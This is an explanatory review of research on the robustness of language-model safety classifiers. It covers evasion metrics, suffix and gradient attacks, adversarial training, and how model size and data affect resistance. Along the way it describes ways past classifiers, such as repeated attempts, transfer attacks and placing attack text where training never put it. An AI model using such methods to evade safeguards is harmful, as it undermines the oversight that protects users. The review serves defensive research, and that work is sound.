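# What makes language-model safety classifiers robust to evasion

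## How safety classifiers work and how evasion is measured

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or acceptable. Companies that offer chatbots run one alongside the language model that answers users (the guarded model) and block whatever the classifier flags. They do so because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get harmful help from a model trained to refuse it. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain such as chemical weapons.

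Attackers try to evade safety classifiers by getting harmful content labelled acceptable. Some classifiers resist this much better than others. The likely reasons include the size of the model, the amount and variety of its training data, adversarial training (repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the attacks that succeed), and the text or internal signal that the classifier takes as input. Comparing the importance of these factors requires measurements, but researchers often use the same name for quite different quantities.

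### Where a classifier sits and how people build one

A classifier can read the user's prompt before the guarded model answers, the response as the model generates it, or both together. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks, since users mostly ask for information and the model mostly supplies it. It uses one fine-tuned model for both tasks, with different instructions for each.

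Most of these classifiers are built from an ordinary language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. A final layer then turns the last activations into a probability for every possible next token. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) replaced that final layer with a classification head, a small layer that outputs a score for each label rather than each token, and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 labelled examples per task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, used a similar head to check responses. This head updates its estimate of harm after every token, so the system can cut a response off partway.

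Other developers keep the final layer and have the model write its verdict. Llama Guard's output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and in the unsafe case a second line lists the categories of harm. A score is still available, because the model assigns a probability to each of the two words before it writes one. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, read both probabilities and rescaled them to sum to one:

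$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}$$

*TWGuard* (2026) points out that using only the word a classifier outputs limits users to the model's built-in cut-off, and then recovers a score from the token probabilities.

A linear probe does without the second language model. The guarded model already computes activations while it works, and the probe is a small classifier that reads them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the basic form as

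$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

where $\psi$ is the list of activations at the current token, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The attraction is cost. By their estimate a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for one pass through a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

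### From a score to a decision

All of these designs can yield a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful content but also more harmless content. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The threshold determines both rates, and the pair is called the classifier's operating point.

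Choosing thresholds is as much a policy decision as an engineering one. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one with the highest recall on jailbreak attempts, subject to limits on false positives. For example, the false-positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

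A low false-positive rate can still produce many errors when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It would correctly flag 95 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged and blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

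Five harmful requests get through, and the classifier blocks harmless requests from about 5,000 people. It makes about 53 mistaken blocks for every correct one, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is below 2%. Precision is this low because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by ten thousand to one, not because the classifier is faulty.

Real detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested tools that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, so a random attacked case outscored a random harmless one about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of cases, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial moderation service, warns for this reason that precision on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items is a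 poor guide to performance on real traffic. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish classifier, gives an example where the share of harmful items may determine which classifier performs better. One broad guard model (a released safety classifier built from a language model) does well on test sets where 44% or all of the items are harmful. On real traffic with a few percent of harmful input, its precision was 11.4%, compared with 77.7% for a narrower classifier.

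The statistical quality of a classifier's scores does not determine how well it performs at a given threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found guard models that separate harmful from harmless items well but give unreliable probabilities. A developer can accept unreliable probabilities if the threshold is set in the right place. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) separates the two and judges a probe by its recall and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

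### Why comparisons need a matched false-positive rate

Comparing two classifiers' recall is fair only when their thresholds are set to give the same false-positive rate on the same harmless data. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is not necessarily more robust than one with 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. It may only have a lower threshold, and any classifier can reach perfect recall by flagging everything.

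Comparing classifiers at the same low false-positive rate can reverse their ranking. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, released in 2024, as a safety classifier and ran it with and without a written chain of reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved accuracy at the default threshold, but the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of harmless items there on average. When the researchers tightened the thresholds to a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. The researchers attribute this to reasoning pushing scores towards 0 or 1, even for items the model gets wrong, so that no threshold can separate the mistakes from the correct flags. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same in a newer guard for images and text. In that study, 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were at 0 or 1, and it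 kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

Many comparisons of released products cannot do this matching because they use only the written verdicts. For example, *Poly-Guard* (2025) reported recall, false-positive rate and a combined score for 19 guard models and moderation services, each at the operating point its maker chose. These figures describe what a buyer gets by default, but part of the difference between two products may come from their settings.

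Matching also has to use relevant harmless data. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. The gaps get much larger on harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not assure a low rate on legitimate requests about the same topics as harmful ones. The same threshold can therefore produce quite different false-positive rates for a chemistry teacher and a casual user.

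### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, and interpreting it requires knowing how a study defines success. Howe and colleagues count an attack on their classifiers as successful if it makes the classifier mislabel an item it had labelled correctly before the attack. This keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested a whole system and graded its answers instead. In their test with human attackers, an answer counted as a success if its score on a list of expected technical details was at least half that of answers from a model with no safeguards.

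A judge, usually another language model, applies such rules, and judges err. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out the consequence. If the true success rate is $q$, and the judge recognises a share $R$ of real successes while wrongly crediting a share $F$ of failures, then the measured rate will on average be

$$Rq + F(1-q)$$

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems' outputs.

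Differences in the number of attempts can distort comparisons even more. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. For $K$ attempts with a chance $p$ each, it is $1-(1-p)^K$. A paper could report either 5% or 64% as the "attack success rate" of the same attack on the same classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison, on a model from 2023, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 sampled responses per question in which to succeed and the second had one.

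Real attempts are not independent, because requests differ in difficulty, so the 64% should not be taken as a forecast. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of passing on each attempt and the other half never pass. The average chance is still 5%, but only 44% of requests get through within twenty attempts, and further attempts can never raise the share above 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this pattern in repeated attempts on jailbreaking prompts and mathematics problems. For any single item, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average over all items falls more slowly, because the hardest items make up most of the remaining failures.

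Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict how an attack's success rate grows with repeated attempts in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chance of success on a single attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and derive that the success rate after $N$ attempts approaches $1 - C N^{-\alpha}$. Here $C$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. Attacks differ in $\alpha$, so their ranking can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

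Attempts also affect one another. A person who reads a refusal may reword the next attempt more cleverly, which raises its odds of evading the classifier. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated flags limits how many attempts an attacker can make. Resending the same prompt gains nothing if the classifier always gives it the same score.

### Old attacks, new attacks and attackers who respond

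A fixed test set is a stored list of prompts or conversations. It is easy to run, and it tests every classifier on the same material. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. But people wrote those attacks against an earlier system. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, where an improved classifier did better than its predecessor on stored attacks, but nobody had yet designed attacks against the improved one. Public test sets can also leak into training data, and outsiders usually cannot check a company's training data for them.

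Held-out attacks are attack types absent from the classifier's training data. They test whether a classifier has learned to recognise harm or only the kinds of attack it was trained on. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text transformations missing from their training pipeline. A held-out set is fixed, however, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the particular classifier's responses and adjusts the attack, as any determined adversary would. A good result on held-out attacks is therefore weak evidence of how long a classifier will withstand an adaptive one.

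How fast an attacker can adapt depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes to the text would lower the harm score most. One who sees only the scores can try variants and keep the better ones. One who sees only the verdict cannot tell when an attempt nearly worked. Howe and colleagues used an attack of each type. Anyone who downloads a guard model has its weights, whereas users of a hosted chatbot normally see only a refusal. They can still develop an attack on a different model and then try it on the chatbot, which researchers call a transfer attack. Knowing the system's design also helps. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to the people attacking it and, for most of the programme, told them which answers from a first submission had met the standard, which a real attacker without technical training would struggle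 to judge.

### Passing the classifier is half of the attack

An attacker who wants help from a guarded model must write a request that the classifier lets through and that the model still understands well enough to answer correctly and usefully. Heavy disguise makes the request more likely to pass the classifier but harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by having Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, answer difficult science questions under two attacks that scatter a request and obscure the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They note that this gap is worrying because it suggests an attacker could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

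Rewording a prompt to get it past a classifier can also make it less likely to produce a harmful answer. When Sharma and colleagues sent a sample of their attackers' prompts to a model without safeguards, only about 16% drew an answer that met the standard for harm. They suspect that the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to evade the classifiers. A test that only counts the harmful prompts a classifier misses will therefore tend to overstate the danger to the whole system. It can also count a prompt as evasion when the prompt is no longer harmful. Howe and colleagues guarded against this second error by checking that the attacks in their tasks left the correct label unchanged.

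### What each kind of evidence can show about causes

An experiment that changes one factor and holds the rest fixed can show that the factor causes a difference in robustness. To study size, Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models from the same family on the same examples for the same number of passes and attacked them in the same way. If the larger models then resist attacks better, the difference cannot be due to the fine-tuning data or the choice of threshold. However, such an experiment cannot show how widely the result applies. Several of their tasks, such as spotting spam or judging film reviews, are very different from classifying questions about weapons, and a trend in one model family may not hold in another.

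Comparing finished products shows which one currently does better on a given set of attacks, but not why. The products differ in size, training data, training method, threshold and what they are meant to flag. Inan and colleagues noted the last of these differences in 2023. A classifier with no category for weapons, for example, will look weak on a test about weapons. If the largest guard model comes first, its size may have helped, or its maker may have had more data. A ranking can still suggest a cause to test, and it can count against a theory that predicted a different order.

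Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming, in which people try to break a system on purpose, as an existence proof. One verified success establishes a weakness, even if the average success rate is low. A failure to find one is harder to interpret, because it depends on the attackers' skill, time, pay and knowledge. Red teaming can help identify causes when the same protocol covers two systems that differ in one respect, but in practice they tend to differ in other ways too. When Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier designs, the classifiers guarded different models and received different amounts of attack. They reported successes per thousand queries to allow for the unequal effort and argued that the choice of guarded model mattered little. The argument is plausible, but it rests on earlier results from the same company, and the red-teaming comparison did not test it.

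## Controlled experiments on model size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained classifiers that differ more than a thousandfold in size and attacked them with the same methods, first with no defence and then after successive rounds of adversarial training. Size alone did not reliably improve robustness. Larger models resisted attacks much better on some tasks, but did no better or even worse on others. Adversarial training sharply reduced attack success at every size, but it used far more computation than a single attack and failed to protect the models when the attack text was moved to the start of the prompt.

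### The models, tasks and attacks

Earlier red-teaming work had found a weak link between model size and robustness, but it covered only three sizes, too few to show a trend. Pythia, a family of research language models from 2023, comes in ten sizes, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters when the models are used as classifiers. Its developers trained every model on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of public text, so the models differ in little besides size.

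Howe and colleagues repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5, a more capable model family from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Alibaba has not released the training data. They estimate that the smallest model was trained on about 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion, so a difference between two Qwen models could come from the data as well as the size.

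Each model learned each task separately, from 20,000 examples. The table gives accuracy before any attack, taking the worst training run at each size.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Pythia, smallest and largest | Qwen2.5, smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0%, 99.0% | 99.5%, 99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1%, 95.5% | 95.0%, 96.5% |
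| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | 60.9%, 60.9% | 67.0%, 71.0% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless | 59.4%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords match | 99.5%, 99.5% | not tested |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6%, 96.0% | not tested |

Helpful and Harmless are much harder than the rest. They come from a dataset of human preferences between pairs of conversations, and random guessing would score about 50% on them.

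All three automated attacks add a short piece of text to the end of an otherwise unchanged example. The random attack tries random text until something works or its budget runs out. The beam-search attack uses the classifier's scores to find better text, and the gradient attack uses the classifier's weights. Each attack tailors its text to a single example, which makes the gradient attack very strong because its text doesn't have to work on any others.

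The researchers measured attack success only on examples that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. They adjusted attack strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. The gradient attack ran for ten steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch and two on the other tasks. Success rates can therefore be compared between model sizes on the same task, but not between tasks.

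### Larger models without adversarial training

On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, model size made no visible difference. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Larger models were more robust on Spam over the full range of sizes. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the project's earlier results, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, said the attack success rate fell from roughly 90% to 10% as the number of parameters increased a thousandfold. He called the effect weak and the pattern noisy. A company choosing between guard models with one billion and eight billion parameters could easily find that the larger one is no more robust.

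The results for Qwen2.5 were even less consistent. Larger models resisted attacks better on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and Helpful showed no obvious trend. The gaps between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia. The narrower range of sizes explains some of this, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data explain more. Larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training data, so small Qwen2.5 models may have picked up some of the larger models' robustness. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a base model's training data could matter more to a classifier's robustness than the model's size.

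Some of the irregularity seems to come from chance in training. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report from the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers from copies of Pythia models saved during the last 3% of pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text). Copies of the same model differed widely in how well they resisted attack. Changing the saved copy or the random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

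Their explanation is that training can reach many solutions that do equally well on ordinary examples, only some of which happen to resist attacks. Pythia's developers trained each size only once, so a dip in robustness at one size may be due to chance in that run. Likewise, if two released guard models differ in both size and robustness, chance could account for much of the difference in robustness. Finding out would require training each model several times.

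Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5 chat models, which answer requests instead of classifying them. Robustness increased with every step up in model size. They think this is because the models had already had safety training, since larger models in their other experiments gained more from each round of adversarial training.

### What extra computation buys an attacker

Attack success rises much more regularly with the attacker's effort than it falls with model size. Howe and colleagues measured effort in arithmetic operations and divided it by the number of operations used to pretrain the model under attack. The division makes the comparison between sizes fair. Pretraining a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, which for Pythia's 300 billion tokens comes to

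$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{12} \times N$$

One step of an attack also takes compute proportional to $N$, because the attacker has to run the model. Dividing attack compute by pretraining compute cancels the $N$, so a given number of steps is the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model. Without this correction, a larger model would look harder to attack simply because it takes more compute to run.

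If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's compute, the results fall close to a straight line of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The number $a$ measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attacker multiplies the compute by ten. The success rate rises to about 9% if $a$ is 1, but only to about 3% if $a$ is 0.5. A defender therefore wants $a$ to shrink as models grow.

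The researchers fitted a line to test whether $a$ changes with model size. The table gives the fitted change in $a$ for each tenfold increase in the size of a Pythia model under the gradient attack, along with $R^2$, the share of the variation in $a$ that the line accounts for.

| Task | Change in $a$ per tenfold increase in size | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 |
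| Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |

Only IMDB and Helpful show a clear benefit from size. Harmless, the task closest to safety moderation, shows a trend in the same direction, but the fitted line explains less than a fifth of the variation. With other combinations of model and attack, larger models sometimes do better and sometimes do worse. For example, Howe and colleagues found that larger models in both families did worse by this measure against the beam-search attack on Spam, with fitted changes of +0.14 for Pythia and +0.25 for Qwen2.5. Each Qwen2.5 fit uses only four or five model sizes, so one outlier can change its slope.

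### The adversarial training loop

Most companies give a model some safety training before they release it, so the undefended classifiers are partly a baseline. Howe and colleagues took these classifiers and ran them repeatedly through the same loop:

1. Attack a random sample of the training examples, using the classifier in its current state.
2. Add 200 newly attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
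3. Train the classifier on 1,000 examples, drawn partly from the pool and partly from the original training set.
4. Save a copy for testing, then start the next round.

In the first round, 200 of the 1,000 examples contain attacks. The number rises by 200 each round until it reaches 800 in the fourth, and then stays there. From then on, the sampling favours recent attacks and those that still fool the classifier. Gleave explains that without the remaining ordinary examples, the model would lose the ability to do its original task.

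The attacks also get stronger during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding mistakes. The gradient attack starts at about 8 steps and reaches 64 by the last round.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the gradient attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, even though the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training. Further rounds cut the rate to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

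A small amount of adversarial training made Pythia spam classifiers much more robust. Before it, an attacker who used a millionth of a model's pretraining compute on one email could flip the classifier's label half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, attacks with the same compute succeeded less than 10% of the time. Very few changes in model size improved robustness as much.

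### Fewer examples, more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, and therefore fewer examples, since every round uses 1,000. But they needed more computation overall. A model ten times the size takes about ten times as much computation to train and attack for the same number of steps, so it would have to reach the same robustness in a tenth of the rounds to match the smaller model's total, and the larger models did not reduce the number of rounds by that much.

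Comparing models by round is flawed, however, because the attacks strengthened faster for larger models. To spend similar amounts of compute on each size, the researchers planned 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model and only 5 for the largest, and they raised the attack strength from its starting level to its maximum over each model's planned rounds. By round five, the largest model was training on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. The stronger attacks could explain some of the larger models' faster progress. The early report partly eases this concern, because the larger models still improved faster when Howe and colleagues trained models of up to about one billion parameters against a ten-step gradient attack.

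Whether it matters more to use computation or examples efficiently depends on where the attacked examples come from. If software generates them, computation is the main expense, and a smaller classifier may be more economical. If people write them, each one takes hours of skilled work, and a model that learns more from each example could save more money than it costs to run. The 2024 report made this argument for data from human red teams, although nobody in the project trained a model on such data.

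The early report also found that larger models ended up more robust however long training lasted, while attack success rates on small models levelled off higher after 30 rounds. Howe and colleagues warned that small models might catch up if given the same compute as large ones. The later results partly support this warning, since attack success rates on small models also fell below 5% with up to 60 rounds of training against increasingly strong attacks. Howe and colleagues found that large models that started with an advantage kept it, but adversarial training did not widen it.

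### Attacks that were not part of the training

A developer cannot know which attacks a classifier will face, so Howe and colleagues tested the trained models on attacks that differed from those used in training. The results depended on how the new attack differed.

Models of every size trained against the gradient attack also resisted the weaker beam-search attack, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted the gradient attack. More training kept improving this resistance, with no sign of levelling off. The protection also extended to a longer gradient attack, with 128 steps instead of 64, and the rate of improvement was again similar across sizes.

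Training on a weak attack helped much less against a strong one. When the researchers trained classifiers on examples ending in random text and tested them with the gradient attack, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less. The researchers suspect that small models start out so crude that simply seeing odd text at the end of an example helps them, while larger models have already learned to handle such text and need better attacks to improve.

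This reverses what the project first reported. In 2024 Howe and colleagues wrote that training on random text protected only the larger models against the gradient attack, and described a sharp change at around 100 million parameters. One difference that could explain the reversal is that the later work trained the smallest models on random text for as many as 250 rounds, which would have given them far more time to learn. Because the finding reversed when the set-up changed, it would be unwise to choose a classifier's size based on it.

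The most informative tests moved the attack text from the end of the prompt, where it had always been during training, to 90% of the way through. Large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters handled the new position on Spam but not on the much harder Harmless task.

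When the attack text came at the start of the prompt, the protection did not reliably carry over at any size tested. On Spam, the researchers tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, with only one random seed because the test takes a lot of compute. The attack method and the email were unchanged, so the classifiers had apparently learned something closer to distrusting strange text at the end than to judging the email and ignoring the rest. The early report had included a similar guess, that larger models learn to disregard a suspicious-looking ending.

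Putting attack text in many positions during training would probably close this particular gap, though the researchers did not try it. But an attacker can vary much more than position, and these results suggest that adversarial training protects best against attacks similar to those in the training pool. Larger models seem to extend that protection to somewhat less similar attacks. A high score against a familiar attack is weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle unfamiliar ones.

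Filtering out improbable text before classification is also only a partial defense. Howe and colleagues tried such a filter in a small check on 21 examples, and the probability of ordinary text varied so much that no cut-off separated it cleanly from attacked text.

### Who gains when both sides spend more

Both sides can buy better results with more computation, which raises the question of who gains if both keep spending. Let $D$ be the compute a defender spends on adversarial training, including the cost of generating the attacks. Let $A$ be the compute an attacker then needs, per example, for a 2% chance of success. Suppose the two are related by

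$$A = cD^s$$

where $c$ and $s$ are constants for a given model. If $s$ is 1, doubling the defence budget doubles the attacker's cost and the sides stay level. If $s$ is above 1, the defender gains from an equal escalation, and if it is below 1 the attacker does.

Suppose $s = 0.5$. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker's cost rises by a factor of $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubles spending then has 41% more than the 2% success rate requires, and so succeeds more often than before. Doubling the attacker's cost requires four times the defence budget, and raising it tenfold requires a hundred times the budget. In general, multiplying the attacker's cost by $k$ requires multiplying the defence budget by $k^{1/s}$.

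Howe and colleagues plotted $A$ against $D$ on logarithmic scales, where $s$ is the slope of the line. For Pythia on Spam, the slope was below 1 at every model size. They don't give exact slopes, so the example of 0.5 is not a measurement. They report that the slope is even less favourable to the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training. In a talk a few months earlier, Gleave gave a more optimistic account, in which $A$ grows in proportion to $D$, which would be a slope of 1.

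The slope describes only what happens as compute increases, but the starting gap between defender and attacker is also large. Howe and colleagues' chart for the Spam task shows defences using around a ten-thousandth to a hundredth of pretraining compute, and attacks using around a hundred-millionth to a millionth. The defender used roughly ten thousand times as much compute as the attacker used on one example. Gleave called this inefficiency a big problem, though he also pointed out that the companies building the largest models have a great deal of compute.

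The gap overstates the defender's disadvantage in one way. A defender runs adversarial training once, and it then applies to every prompt from every user, while the attacker in the experiment has to use more compute for each example. If adversarial training takes ten thousand times as much compute as attacking one example, the totals would be equal after about ten thousand attacked examples, a small number for a popular chatbot. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a piece of text that works on many requests, also has to do the work only once. The experiment did not measure how much compute it takes to find one, so the chart is a poor guide to how attackers and defenders compare in that case.

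### Why larger models might still favour defence

Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, even with slopes below 1. Their argument is based on $c$, the constant in front, rather than $s$. When models are adversarially trained with the same share of their pretraining compute, attacks on larger models tend to require a larger share of that compute, so the lines for larger models are higher and further to the left on the chart. If that shift continues as models grow, attacking one example will at some point take more compute than the adversarial training did.

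Suppose, purely for illustration, that every tenfold increase in model size raised the share of compute an attacker needs tenfold and left the defender's share unchanged. Closing a ten-thousandfold gap between the two would still take models ten thousand times larger than those in the experiment, which is a long extrapolation. A slower shift would require even larger models, and the way attacks behave could change long before models reached that size.

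The argument also relies on measuring both budgets as shares of pretraining compute. A larger model takes more arithmetic operations to bring to a given level of robustness. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with a smaller classifier, while one whose defence budget grows with its models may do better with a larger one.

Gleave drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the earlier results, saying that the balance still strongly favoured attackers and did not seem to change much with model size, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. This objection is weaker for safety classifiers than for chatbots, because an attacker wants help from the guarded model, and putting a larger classifier in front of the same model does not make that help more valuable.

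Defences that need less compute could also change the balance. Producing training examples with the gradient attack takes a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues mention methods that disturb a model's internal activations directly, without searching for text, and suggest that these might improve the slope. The measured balance therefore applies to one method of adversarial training, and a better method could change it even at the same model size.

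### How far the results apply to safety classifiers

Most of the tasks are far from safety moderation, but they have clear answers and are easy enough for tiny models, which made it possible to compare ten model sizes. Harmless comes closest, and Gleave suggested in his talk that a classifier trained on it could filter a chatbot's outputs. However, the task is to pick the less harmful of two conversations, while filtering requires judging whether a single conversation is harmful enough to block.

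The low accuracy on Harmless also means that larger models might look more robust there simply because they are better at the task. Counting only examples that the classifier first got right still includes lucky guesses. Suppose a classifier can classify a share $k$ of the examples and labels the rest at random, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/2$. An accuracy of 59.4%, the figure for the smallest Pythia model, implies that it can classify only about 19% of the examples and that about two thirds of its correct labels are luck. At 71%, the figure for the largest Qwen2.5 model, luck accounts for about 40%. Real classifiers do not divide examples this neatly, but low-confidence labels should be easier to flip.

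The same objection applies to some extent to film reviews, where accuracy also rose with size. But higher accuracy cannot fully explain the gain in robustness there, because accuracy on WordLength rose by a similar amount and robustness did not improve. The objection does not apply to Spam, where every model scores at least 98%, and larger models were not consistently more robust on that task.

The experiment also counts a flipped label in either direction as a failure, so an attack that turns a harmless email into "spam" scores the same as one that gets spam past the classifier, though only the second is evasion. The researchers did not set the classifiers to the same false-positive rate. Their test sets held 500 examples. If half of those are harmless, a false-positive rate of 0.5% amounts to about one email, too few to show whether adversarial training had made a classifier more likely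 to flag harmless text.

The attacks cover a small part of what real users try. All of them add a short string and leave the request intact, whereas people also reword, translate, disguise or split up a request. Howe and colleagues listed rewording as future work. The gradient attack also needs the classifier's weights, which users of a hosted chatbot do not have. The added text had to fool only a classifier and did not also have to get a useful answer from a model guarded by it.

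Finally, both model families are old, and by 2026 the best open models were far ahead of Qwen2.5. The specific success rates are therefore out of date, and the effect of size was measured only up to 14 billion parameters. The finding most likely to last is that adversarial training lowers attack success, because it appeared at every size and in both families. The effect of size is much less settled. Experiments on actual moderation tasks, such as Anthropic's comparison of classifiers of different sizes, are more relevant to that question than further experiments on spam filters would be. Experiments with adversarially trained guard models can likewise show whether the gains hold for harmful requests, where the attacks change the wording of the request itself.

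## Developers' experiments on data quantity, data variety and size

In Anthropic's own experiments on classifiers that block questions about chemical weapons, larger models resisted attacks better. Sharma and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and the number of kinds of disguise it contained, and increasing either helped. However, they tested every classifier on stored attacks. Other developers have also found that extra data can help a lot, help very little or do harm, depending on what the data contain.

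### How Anthropic makes its training data

The process starts with a constitution, a list of rules that describe what to block and what to allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the rules on harmful content cover topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The rules on harmless content cover ordinary chemistry, such as school lessons and the properties of cleaning products. They also cover unrelated subjects, including other crimes such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is only supposed to catch chemical-weapons content.

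Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training examples in several steps:

1. A language model trained to help with any request, harmful or not, writes prompts for the categories in the rules, and then harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. Another language model filters out examples in which the first one refused.
3. Software rewrites the examples while keeping their meaning. These transformations include translation, rewording and known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
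4. In automated red teaming, a language model gets descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
5. The developers add a large pool of harmless text, which they collected from contractors and not from customers' conversations.

The developers can quickly cover a new threat by changing the written rules and generating the data again. Transforming examples is data augmentation, not adversarial training, because the developers choose the transformations in advance.

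### Three scaling experiments

Sharma and colleagues measured recall on jailbreak attempts at a fixed false-positive rate. They plotted the results but described only the direction of each trend in the text.

To test the effect of model size, the developers fine-tuned models of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series with the same settings and amount of data. Recall rose consistently with size. Larger classifiers that read prompts also lost less recall when the attacks used techniques missing from their training data.

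To test the effect of data quantity, the developers fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on subsets of the training data. Recall improved substantially as the subsets grew. But larger subsets also contained more distinct requests and more combinations of disguises, so part of the improvement may come from variety rather than quantity.

The experiment on transformations comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. The researchers increased the number of transformations while using only a quarter of the training tokens. If every run used the same number of tokens, as their description suggests, each added transformation replaced examples of other kinds instead of enlarging the dataset. They report that recall generally rose with more transformations, a weaker claim than the one they make for size.

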